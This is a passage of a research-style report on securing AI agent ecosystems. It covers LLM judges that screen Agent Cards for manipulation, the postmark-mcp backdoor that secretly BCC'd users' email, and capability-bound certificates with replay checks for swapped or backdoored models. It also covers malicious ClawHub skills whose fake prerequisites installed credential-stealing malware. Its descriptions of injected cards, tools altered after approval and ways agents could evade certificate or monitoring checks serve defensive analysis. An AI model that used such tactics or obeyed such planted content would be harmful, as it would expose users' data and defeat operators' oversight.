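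They used three sets of cards. The first was the 310 surveyed cards, 28 of which the annotators considered suspicious or malicious. The second set allowed a more controlled test. They took 60 benign cards from the survey and made ten altered versions of each, one for each manipulation, which gave 600 manipulated cards and 60 untouched controls. For the third set, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 260 synthetic manipulative cards, which varied in subtlety and covered settings such as healthcare and law. In the table, recall is the share of bad cards that the judge flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cards that it flagged.

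| Judge | Surveyed: recall | Surveyed: FPR | Altered: recall | Altered: FPR | Synthetic: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
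| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

A false-positive rate can't be calculated for the synthetic cards because none of them is benign. Recall on that set ranges from 25.8% to 92.3% depending on the judge, so an operator could lose most of the protection just by switching judges.

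Phi-4 looks perfect on the surveyed cards and poor on the synthetic ones, partly because it flagged almost half of the benign surveyed cards. A judge that flags so many cards will catch most of the bad ones. The scoring was also looser on the surveyed cards, where either "suspicious" or "malicious" counted as catching a bad card, while on the other two sets only "malicious" counted.

Even the best judge, GPT-5.5, had uneven results across the ten manipulations. On synthetic cards it caught every indirect injection but only 67% of metadata gaps, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each caught 93% of those gaps. Two judges together might therefore catch more manipulations than one, though they would also raise more false alarms.

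### False alarms when malicious cards are rare

The best result on altered cards, 97.0% recall with 1.7% false positives, sounds close to a solution. Its practical value depends on how many malicious cards there are to find. Suppose the judge reads 31,000 cards and 100 of them are malicious, the same proportion as in the survey. It catches 97 of these. It also flags 1.7% of the other 30,900, which is about 525 cards. For every true alarm there are more than five false ones, and the probability that a flagged card is malicious is only about 16%:

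P(malicious | flagged) = (0.970 × 1/310) / (0.970 × 1/310 + 0.017 × 309/310) ≈ 0.16

The false-positive rate in this calculation is uncertain because it comes from a single mistake on 60 controls, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%. On the 282 benign cards in the survey, the same judge had a false-positive rate of 5.0%, which would mean about 16 false alarms for every true one.

The figure of one malicious card in 310 is just as uncertain, because it also rests on a single case. Orchestrators don't pick cards at random from the web, and attackers write their cards to be found, so malicious cards could be much more common among candidates for a valuable job than in the survey. Alarms would then be more reliable. Of the 39 surveyed cards that GPT-5.5 flagged, the annotators had judged 25 suspicious or malicious, so an operator who also wants to stop suspicious cards will see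 fewer false alarms.

A person could review a few dozen flagged cards in an afternoon, but this gives up some of the automation that A2A is meant to provide. Automatically rejecting every flagged card also shuts out honest publishers whose cards were wrongly flagged. New agents would be affected most, since they have no track record to weigh against the judge's verdict.

### What the text of a card cannot show

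All these error rates measure the judges against labels from annotators who saw only the cards and never called the agents. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe the labels as a verdict on the advertised metadata, not on how the provider behaves. "Benign" therefore means only that a card shows no visible sign of manipulation. Some of the 282 benign cards may list skills that their agents lack, and the survey cannot show how many.

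Red Hat's *Who’s really calling?* compares an Agent Card to a business card, on which anyone can print that they are a doctor. An expert coding service could likewise publish exactly the same skill entry as the hospital's untested supplier. If t is the text of the card, any judge that sees only t must treat the two agents alike:

P(flag | t, claim is true) = P(flag | t, claim is false)

A better model cannot change this, because the difference between the two agents is not in its input. The judge could use outside knowledge to reject an impossible claim, but a claim to code medical records is plausible.

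GPT-5.5 caught skill deception in 98% of the altered cards, but the researchers had made those cards by adding deceptive material to a benign original, so there was something in the text for the judge to find. The hospital's supplier wrote a short, ordinary sentence that is false, so its card has nothing odd in it for a judge to notice.

Text screening could even favour a supplier that never tested its agent over a more careful competitor. SecCard treats unsupported performance figures as a sign of ranking manipulation, but the card has no standard field for evidence. A firm that tested its agent on thousands of records could therefore lose points for stating the measured accuracy, while the supplier that ran no tests would pass because it has no figure to report.

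## Tools that change after approval and certificates tied to a tool list

SecCard and similar filters check a manifest as it stands when they read it. The publisher can later change the manifest or the software behind it. This has already happened outside the laboratory, with an MCP package that forwarded its users' email to a stranger.

### How an MCP server describes its tools

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. It may run on the user's own computer or on somebody else's. The agent's client software asks it for a list of tools, and a language model reads the list to decide which tool to call. In the July 2026 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server add a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations to each tool's name, description and input schema. An email tool might have this entry:

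```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Sends an email to the given address.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    }
  },
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": false }
}
```

None of the standard fields holds a version number or a signature.

In a March blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe four annotations, which are yes-or-no hints about how a tool behaves: whether it only reads data, whether its changes can destroy something, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether it deals with outside parties. If a server leaves the hints out, clients are supposed to assume the riskiest answer to each. These hints are close to permission claims, and a dishonest publisher has a reason to declare a tool read-only, because a client may then skip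 its confirmation prompt.

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it lets each client decide which servers to trust. When annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it knows it cannot trust. The maintainers now answer that annotations can improve displays and prompts, but firm guarantees have to come from sandboxing or network controls. They also report that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. Users of these clients therefore decide whether to trust a server only once, when they know least about it.

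### Why an approval outlasts the tool

The specification allows a server's tool list to change over time. It recommends, but does not require, that a server that supports change notices send one to subscribed clients when the list changes. A dishonest server could withhold the notice. Even a server that follows the recommendation only reports changes to the list, so it could rewrite the code behind `send_email` without sending a notice if the tool's entry stayed the same.

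*ETDI* explains that clients typically store an approval under the tool's name, or for the length of a session, and do not fetch the full definition again to compare it before each call. If a tool changes but keeps the same name and version, nothing prompts the client to ask the user for approval again.

### The postmark-mcp incident

On 15 September 2025, a developer with the username phanpak uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, the public registry for JavaScript code (The Hacker News, 2025). The package let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, a commercial email delivery service. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, found that the developer had copied the code from Postmark's official GitHub repository. Postmark's *Security Alert* denies any involvement and says the company had not yet published its own MCP server on npm. A programmer who looked there for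 the official server would have found only the copy.

Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy (BCC) of every outgoing email to an address on a website that Koi thought was probably another of the developer's projects. The emails could include password resets and invoices.

Koi reports that nothing else changed. The tool still sent the emails it was asked to send, so its description remained accurate but incomplete. Showing the user each email before the client passed it on would not have helped, because the server added the extra recipient afterwards. A firewall that let the server contact only Postmark would probably have failed too, because Postmark itself delivers blind copies.

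Koi's automated scanner flagged a suspicious change in behaviour at version 1.0.16, and its researchers then read the code. They asked the developer for an explanation and got no reply, but he deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new downloads, but installed copies kept running. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record published on 26 September in the vulnerability database OSV, also gives 1.0.16 as the version in which the package turned malicious.

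It is uncertain how many people the backdoor affected. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use and treated each of those as one organisation. It then assumed 10 to 50 emails a day from each:

1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations

300 × 10 to 50 = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi calls this estimate a guess, and only the first number is a measurement. The company also sells software that detects such packages, so it benefits from a high estimate. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total, about one week's worth at Koi's rate. Download counts can include automated systems and repeat installs, and they do not show how many copies ever sent an email.

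The length of the clean period is also uncertain. Koi writes that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, an advisory from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. If that date and the upload date are both right, the developer published all the clean versions in about two days.

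Accounts also differ on who was responsible. Postmark describes an impostor who deliberately built trust before adding the backdoor. Koi describes a software engineer with a real name and a history of legitimate projects, and says that nobody can know why he did it. The security firm NopalCyber says that somebody had compromised the publisher's account. If the address that received the copies did belong to the developer, that is evidence against NopalCyber's version, though an intruder could have used the address to shift the blame.

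According to all three accounts, a clean record came before the abuse. On the day before version 1.0.16 appeared, a trust score based on past behaviour would have reflected about fifteen faultless releases and a publisher who maintained 31 other packages. That record was accurate, but it described code that the next update replaced. A score that counted releases would have been easy to inflate, since a publisher can put out many harmless versions in an afternoon. The bootstrap problem returns with every update because the new version has no history of its own.

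### Signed and versioned tool definitions

One remedy is to tie the approval to a hash of what the user approved. *ETDI* proposes this for single tools. The provider signs a definition that contains the tool's description, schemas, version and required permissions. When a client first meets the tool, it verifies the signature, asks the user for approval and stores the version with a hash of the definition. It compares any definition it receives later with the stored version and hash. The client asks for approval again if the version is newer, or if the hash has changed under the same version number. If the provider offers an older version than the approved one, the client follows the operator's policy.

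The scheme would catch a provider who quietly adds a permission to the definition. It may not catch the paper's example of the wallpaper tool, where the provider changes only the code on the server. *ETDI* suggests that the definition could also include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of its inputs and outputs. But the contract and its hash would stay the same if the tool copied the files while still accepting the same inputs and returning the same wallpaper.

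Products may adopt parts of this approach without the signatures. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for software that inspects traffic between agents and tools, includes "schema drift" detection.

### Zhou's capability-bound certificates

Zhou's *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a single-author preprint from March 2026, ties approval to an agent's whole set of tools. An agent can acquire new tools while it runs, and Zhou argues that existing identity systems do not detect this because they check who the agent is, not whether its abilities have grown since the last review. Zhou calls this undetected growth "silent capability escalation".

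The proposed certificate contains the agent's public key and dates of validity, as an ordinary one would. It adds the model that the agent claims to run, limits on how far it may delegate, a statement of how reproducible its output is, and a hash of its skills manifest, which here means its list of tools. If S(t) is the list at time t, the hash is

H(t) = SHA-256(canonical(S(t)))

where the canonical form sorts the tools and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. An A2A agent could carry the certificate in an optional extension of its Agent Card. Whenever H(t) differs from the hash in the certificate, the system denies the agent all access.

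Suppose an accounting firm runs an agent that reads invoices and emails reminders to clients. An issuer approves these two tools and signs the certificate. A month later, the agent picks up a third tool, which exports the client list. The hashes below are invented and shortened:

| | At approval | After the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | `read_invoices`, `send_email` | `export_clients`, `read_invoices`, `send_email` |
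| Hash of the current list | 7c41…e9 | d05b…32 |
| Hash in the certificate | 7c41…e9 | 7c41…e9 |
| Access | Allowed | Denied |

The issuer's signature is still valid because nobody has changed the certificate, but the certificate fails because it no longer matches the agent's tools. The agent also loses the two tools that the issuer approved, so the firm's reminders stop until the issuer signs a new certificate for all three.

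The comparison requires an accurate list of the tools in use. If a compromised agent computed its own hash, it could leave out the new tool. Software outside the agent therefore has to observe its tool calls, and one of Zhou's prototypes is a proxy that checks them.

Zhou assumes that an attacker can take over agents, swap their models, give them new tools and tamper with records, but cannot break the cryptography. Zhou also assumes that people, organisations and certificate issuers are honest.

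Zhou offers a second version, based on zero-knowledge proofs, for agents whose tools may need to stay hidden from competitors. It lets an agent prove that it holds an approved list without disclosing the list. Verification takes 13.8 milliseconds, compared with about 0.1 for the first version.

### Checking the model by running it again

A compromised agent could keep its approved tools and replace its model, or write its answers by some other means and sign them. The certificate check would still pass. Zhou's second mechanism looks for this by replay. A verifier takes a recorded input, runs the declared model on it with the same settings, and compares the new output with the old one. The main measure of similarity counts the positions at which the two texts have the same character:

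CharMatch = matching positions / length of the longer text

The agent passes if the result reaches a threshold θ. The test depends on models giving nearly the same output every time. Zhou cites earlier work in which more than 98% of tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce, were identical on a second run with fixed settings.

Zhou's own measurements are much less encouraging. They cover nine models from seven providers, reached through a commercial service at temperature 0, the setting that is meant to remove randomness:

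| Model | Mean CharMatch between runs of the same model |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Outputs from different models had a mean score of 0.114, not far below Kimi's score against itself. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5 reason at length before they answer, and all three are in the lower half of the table. Replay may therefore work badly for models that reason at length, which many agents now use.

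Part of the trouble is that CharMatch compares texts position by position. If one run gives "paid in full" and the next gives "was paid in full", the extra word shifts every later character, so the texts match at only one of 16 positions and CharMatch is 0.06, although the meaning is the same.

Zhou finds that the best single threshold for CharMatch is 0.146. At that threshold, the shares of same-model and different-model pairs classified correctly add up to 1.572, an average of about 79%. For prose, Zhou suggests a looser threshold of 0.10 and writes that different models score well below it, but the reported mean for different models is 0.114, which is above it. The paper also reports 5,400 calls, although nine models, 100 prompts and 10 repetitions would need 9,000. These may be slips that a reviewer would have caught, but they leave the evidence for replay on prose rather weak.

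Several replays together can say more than one. If an agent passes n independent checks, then with confidence 1 − α the share of its tasks on which a replay would fail is at most

ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

If an agent passes all of 50 checks, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 9% with 99% confidence (α = 0.01). With 200 checks, the limit is 2.3%. These limits hold only if the test inputs resemble the agent's real work and the agent cannot recognise them as tests. An attacker who misbehaves on one job in a thousand would usually pass either set of checks.

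The bound also applies only if the agent passes every check. An honest agent whose replays succeed 95% of the time would have only about an 8% chance of passing all 50 (0.95⁵⁰). Software that generates code may be consistent enough, since Zhou reports near-perfect repetition there, but an honest agent that writes prose reviews of contracts might often fail.

Replay works better when an attacker retrains the model. Zhou implanted three kinds of backdoor in each of three small open models, and replay detected the change in about 99% of trials. The retraining had altered the models' ordinary answers so much that their mean CharMatch with the originals was 0.057. Zhou concedes that a more careful attacker might keep a backdoored model closer to the original.

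### The interaction ledger

Replay needs a reliable record of what the agent received. Zhou's third mechanism is a ledger of every exchange between agents. Each entry records the time, the two parties, hashes of the input and output, the model version and the hash of the tool list, and both parties sign it. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks its link to the next.

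The ledger stores only hashes of the messages, which keeps their contents private. In a dispute, an investigator asks the parties for the originals and checks them against the hashes. A compromised agent cannot invent an input for its replay, because an honest sender has already signed the hash of the real one.

Zhou proves that one unverifiable agent in a chain affects everything after it. Suppose a research agent passes notes to an analyst agent, which passes its findings to a writer. If nobody can replay the analyst's work, a perfect replay of the writer shows only that the writer faithfully wrote up what the analyst sent. Zhou therefore recommends putting the most consistent models in the middle of a chain.

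In the current design, one organisation runs the ledger, and Zhou assumes that it does not omit or reorder entries. Several operators could share the job, but writing to the ledger would be slower.

### What the tests covered

Zhou tested all three mechanisms on a five-agent research assistant that made real calls to Claude models. The checks added roughly 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute. The 90 runs without an attack produced no false alarms, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.3%.

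The system then detected all seven planted attacks. The certificate checks caught five, including an unlisted tool, a modified tool and a cheaper model running in place of the declared one. The ledger caught a changed record, and replay caught an agent that returned text chosen by the attacker. Neither OAuth, a common standard for granting access, nor OpenTelemetry, a common standard for logging, caught any of the seven.

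This shows that the software works as designed. It is weaker evidence of how the software would fare against real attackers, because Zhou devised the attacks alongside the defences, and OAuth was never designed to detect a new tool. Nine further attacks were automated tests of the program's logic, and Zhou states that they do not measure resistance to real-world attackers. In two other scenarios, poisoned information and a hijack that spreads between agents, the ledger could only help trace the cause afterwards.

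### Changes that the certificate does not catch

An issuer can hash only what it can see, and it normally cannot see the code of a tool that runs on somebody else's server. Zhou acknowledges that for closed-source tools the hash covers the name, version and interface, so a provider can change the program without changing the hash.

Zhou suggests that replay would fill this gap, since a changed program should produce different output. But replay would not catch a backdoor like the one in postmark-mcp. The assistant asked the tool to send an email, and the tool sent it, along with a hidden copy. A replay of the model would produce the same request and the same report of success with or without the copy. The ledger would have no entry for the copy either, because the server sent it without reporting it to any agent.

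If the tool is a package on the user's own machine, the hash can include its code. Version 1.0.16 would then have voided the certificate, and someone would have had to approve the update. This would have stopped the theft only if that person noticed the one added line.

A tool list is also uninformative if it includes a tool that can run any command on a computer, because the agent can then do almost anything without adding to its tools. Zhou recommends either sandboxing such an agent or monitoring it while it runs. *AgentBound* sandboxes MCP servers by enforcing a manifest of permissions.

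The assumption of honest issuers excludes the case where an issuer signs a list that omits a tool or describes a file-stealing program as a backup service. The certificate would be as valid as a signed Agent Card with a false skill. Zhou cites a separate analysis by Maloyan and Namiot, which counts the lack of capability attestation among MCP's critical weaknesses. A certificate supplies an attestation, but it does not ensure that the issuer has examined the tools. Even a careful issuer would have found nothing wrong with postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15.

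Frequent updates also add to the work of examination. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible because the cryptography for each takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. But if a person spent 15 minutes reviewing each update, that would take 130 hours a year for a single agent.

To reduce the number of new certificates, Zhou proposes automatic renewal and entries that cover a range of versions, such as `web_search@^2.0`. In the usual notation, `^2.0` accepts every later release before 3.0. An entry for `postmark-mcp@^1.0` would therefore have accepted version 1.0.16 without anyone's approval.

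## Malicious skills in the ClawHub registry

The publisher of postmark-mcp released about fifteen harmless versions before the harmful one. The attackers who uploaded large numbers of malicious skills to ClawHub in early 2026 skipped that step, because the registry listed skills from almost anyone without reviewing them.

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's device and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger launched the assistant in 2025 as Clawdbot, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026), and it went viral early the next year.

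### What a skill declares

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them. The main file, SKILL.md, usually opens with a short header and continues in plain language. An invented example:

```
---
name: invoice-sorter
description: Sorts PDF invoices into folders by client.
---
Read each file in the invoices folder, then run
scripts/sort.py to move it to the right client.
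```

*VeriGrey* (2026) explains that an OpenClaw agent chooses among its installed skills by their descriptions and then runs the chosen skill's scripts. The description is therefore a competence claim that determines whether a skill gets used. Often no person reads it. "Find Skills", the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub at the time, let agents search the registry and install more skills on their own.

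Publishers could also declare in the header what access a skill needs, but they rarely did. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched 64,324 ClawHub skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged access, such as running shell commands or reading credentials. About 85% of the skills had at least one sign. Of the 153,986 signs in total, only 450 came from a declaration in the header, and the rest came from text patterns elsewhere in the files. A text pattern does not prove that a skill uses the access, but with so few declarations, users had few permission claims to check. Whatever its header declared, an installed skill could use the agent's full authority because, as Unit 42 points out, nothing isolated the skill from the agent.

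### The ClawHavoc campaign

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) states that a person needed a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish on ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) specifies that it had to be a GitHub account and describes the registry as otherwise open to anyone.

Koi (2026), the company that had exposed postmark-mcp, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. About a third of these posed as cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers. Others claimed to summarise YouTube videos, follow share prices or keep the user's software up to date, and 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch users who mistyped it. Koi's category counts add up to 345, ten more than the campaign's total, so they are approximate.

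The documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program to install first, and that program was the malware. On Windows, it came in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners cannot open. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command into the terminal, which downloaded Atomic Stealer. Criminals rent this program for $500 to $1,000 a month to collect passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

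Fake prerequisites were also the usual method well beyond Koi's sample. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and found a fake prerequisite in 607 of them (86.3%). The manifest thus both misrepresented the skill and served as the means of infection. Many of the harmful instructions were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, according to IT-Administrator's *KI-Assistent OpenClaw wird zur Malware-Falle* (2026), so a reviewer who opened the file could have seen them.

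Some of the six skills outside the main campaign were harder to spot. Two seemed to be working search tools for prediction markets but had a back door hidden about 180 lines into the code. A supposed weather tool sent the agent's settings file, which can hold credentials, to an outside address.

### Downloads and ratings

Paul McCarty, a researcher who investigated the same campaign separately, counted 386 malicious skills that appeared between 27 January and 2 February. The account hightower6eu published 354 of them, which were downloaded almost 7,000 times in total. IT-Administrator writes of thousands of victims, but those 354 skills averaged only about 20 downloads each, and people who downloaded a skill did not necessarily install the fake prerequisite.

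*Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate alternatives. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, had demonstrated this weakness by publishing a skill with a back door and artificially raising its popularity. Many users downloaded the skill.

Even without fraud, downloads seem to be a poor guide. Xiong and Zhang tested whether download counts predicted which listings would remain in the registry. On a scale from −1 to 1, the association was −0.19 in data from March and +0.20 in data from June. Among the June listings that had existed since March, it was −0.35. A ranking formula based on the March result would have been wrong for the June catalogue. Staying listed is also an imperfect measure of safety, since publishers may withdraw harmless skills.

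Other feedback was scarce. In June, 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

### What ClawHub changed

The OpenClaw team was slow to respond at first. McCarty contacted the team several times, and he says Steinberger replied that he had too much to do to address the problem. ClawHub then added a way for users to report skills, according to The Hacker News, and removed many of the malicious ones. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* (2026) found 3,498 skills left after the removals, including some malicious ones.

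By May, ClawHub was scanning skills before publication. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes how three tools examine each new version: ClawHub's own static analysis, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, and VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many antivirus engines. A language-model judge called ClawScan labels the version clean, suspicious or malicious based on the tools' findings and the skill's origin and moderation history.

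The three tools rarely agree. In OpenClaw's own figures for 67,453 skill versions, one tool alone raised 81.9% of the flags, while all three agreed on 0.69% of the flagged skills. Some disagreement is expected because the tools look for different things. To find out how often scanners were right, Xiong and Zhang had two experienced annotators label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The annotators marked 69 as needing human review, a broader standard than "malicious".

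| Scanner | Problem skills that it flagged | Sound skills that it flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50.7% |

Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, the annotators would still have sent about 24% for review. These rates apply to a pool of only 276 skills whose files had not changed since March, so those for the whole registry could be quite different.

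Checks on publishers changed less. *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, from April, states that no skill marketplace tied publications to verified identities. ClawHub did tighten its control of names in June. A machine-written DoNews brief, *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, reports that the security company Manifold had found 23 listings by outsiders under names beginning with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/". There was no evidence of malicious code in them. ClawHub reportedly removed all 23 within two days and added a process for claiming brand names.

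### Later counts

*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 ClawHub skills from a snapshot of 20 April. An automated analysis flagged 2,473 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious after running them and reviewing the evidence by hand. Two publishers accounted for much of the total. By 15 July, all of their malicious skills had disappeared from the registry. Only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable there, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

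| Count | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Share of skills examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 1 February | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Antiy, including removed skills | 5 February | At least 1,184 | Not comparable |
| Koi, update | 16 February | 824 of about 10,700 | 7.7% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 20 April | 627 of 66,157 | 0.9% |

The falling share probably reflects both removals and the large number of new skills, but the methods differ too much to measure the trend precisely. The April figure is a minimum because nobody reviewed the skills that the automated analysis had not flagged. New cases kept appearing after scanning began. On 25 June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more, including two that stole data from Macs.

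### How often descriptions match the code

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) is the largest comparison of what skills declare with what they contain. Wu, Li and Liu work at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Their software checked 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry for 29 capabilities, such as writing files or sending credentials. A parser reads the structured fields and the code, and a language model reads the prose. The software then compares each skill's declared capabilities with its actual ones, as in the definition of capability cloaking, but it also counts capabilities that a skill declares and lacks.

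Wu and colleagues found at least one difference in 80.0% of the skills. They then used rules and a language model to classify the likely cause of 163,754 differences. They attributed 81.1% to oversight, such as poor documentation, and 18.9% to adversarial intent. The oversight group includes 8,004 cases classified as ambiguous.

Two people checked a random sample of 150 differences. Where both could reach a verdict, the evidence supported the software's finding about the skill in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on how one counts unresolved disagreements. Nobody checked the intent labels this way, so the split between oversight and malice is much less certain. The classifier labelled 8.8% of the skills malicious, about nine times the share that *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed in April. Wu and colleagues treat flagged skills as candidates for review.

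They also built a detector on the same evidence. It caught 93% of the malicious skills in a test set of 906, but most of those were synthetic. It caught only 28 (64%) of the 44 real malicious skills.

*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases its main result on human review. Two reviewers independently compared the declarations and contents of ClawHub's 500 most-downloaded skills, and a third settled disagreements. They found inconsistencies in 259 skills, or 51.8%. The reviewers also examined 133 packages from a set of test attacks. Across both groups, they recorded 218 promised behaviours that the skill lacked and 183 direct contradictions. Undeclared behaviours were much rarer, at 41. The team's automated checker found 87% of the inconsistent ClawHub skills, and 87% of the skills it flagged were inconsistent.

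Two other studies used skills from elsewhere. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, studied skills that contain code, taken from Anthropic, OpenAI and two community catalogues. They counted a mismatch only if the code did something relevant to security that the description didn't cover, such as reading a password and sending it to an outside server. Their tool had 84.8% precision and 96.5% recall against human review of the full sample. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) looked for inconsistencies of any kind in skills from GitHub and warns against treating them as evidence of danger.

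| Study | Sample | What counts as a mismatch | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 from ClawHub | Any difference in declared and actual capabilities | 80.0% |
| *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* | 488 from GitHub | Any inconsistency between documentation and behaviour | 67.4% |
| Meng and colleagues | 500 most downloaded on ClawHub | Missing, contradictory or undeclared behaviour | 51.8% |
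| He and colleagues | 4,556 with code, from other sources | Security-relevant behaviour beyond the description | 9.4% |

Most of the spread between 9.4% and 80.0% probably comes from differences in definitions. A skill whose description lists a feature its author never finished counts in the first three rows but not in the last.

### A failure to handle newcomers

The one-week rule checked an account's age but not its conduct. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* concludes that nobody could have distinguished the twelve accounts behind the 1,184 malicious skills Antiy identified from honest new publishers in advance. Once an attacker's account was a week old, its skills competed with everyone else's, and the main evidence for them was a description the attacker had written. ClawHub faced the bootstrap problem and gave new publishers too much initial trust.

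ClawHub could still have limited the attackers without recognising them. One of the twelve accounts published 677 malicious skills. If the registry had allowed each new account only five skills until somebody had reviewed its work, the attackers would have needed at least 237 accounts to publish the same 1,184 skills. They could have opened that many, with difficulty depending on how easily they could get new identities, but a cap would have slowed them and given reviewers more time.

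### The case for open entry

Strict vetting would have mostly affected honest publishers. Even in Koi's first audit, 88% of the skills showed no sign of malice. ClawHub was also so new that few publishers could have had a record there. Xiong and Zhang found that 63% of the listings visible in June dated from March and April. Requiring a good record would have turned most publishers away.

Human review of every skill would have been slow and expensive. In March alone, publishers added 26,229 listings that were still visible in June. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 6,600 hours, or a month's work for about 41 full-time reviewers.

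Automated rejection takes less work but blocks many honest publishers. If Wu and colleagues' detector had screened the April registry at its tested error rates, it would have caught about 400 of the 627 known malicious skills and rejected about 1,440 others. ClawHub's language-model scanner was stricter, labelling 22,862 listings suspicious, more than a third of the registry, but only one malicious. Requiring every description to match its code would exclude about half of the most popular skills, mostly for faults that have little to do with theft.

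*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes giving each manifest one of four verification levels. An unverified skill may run, but a person has to approve every irreversible action it takes. To move up, a skill first needs a trusted signer to attest that it stays within its declared capabilities, and later has to be tested against simulated attacks. As it moves up, its user has to approve fewer actions. The software rejects a manifest that claims a higher level than its signer is authorized to grant.

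This would let new publishers in without giving them the freedom of established ones. It might have stopped the weather tool, since the user would have seen a request to send a settings file to a strange address. It would have been less effective against the fake prerequisites, because the attacker had already persuaded many victims to run the installer themselves, and those same people would have decided whether to approve it.

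## How hardware attestation shows which software an agent runs

ClawHub's scanners could read a skill's files because users download them, but a remote agent's code stays on the publisher's server, and the client receives only a manifest and the replies. The medical-coding firm in the A2A example could therefore pass an examiner's test with one model and serve hospitals with another. Hardware attestation makes such a switch harder to hide because the processor that runs the agent signs a report of the software it has loaded.

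### Protected execution areas

The administrator of an ordinary server can read and change the memory of any program on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware closes to the administrator and the operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one form, the confidential virtual machine, in which the processor encrypts memory with keys that the host never has. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU, where large models run, and encrypts the link between the GPU and the processor.

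Isolation blocks outside access to the protected area but does not show which program is running there. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the platform therefore also computes a measurement, a hash of the exact software image in that area. The platform signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

### One attestation from start to finish

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) names the parties. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The relying party decides whether to deal with the attester, and a verifier examines the evidence on the relying party's behalf. In the medical example, the firm's server is the attester and the hospital's orchestrator is the relying party. The hospital could run its own verifier or use an outside service.

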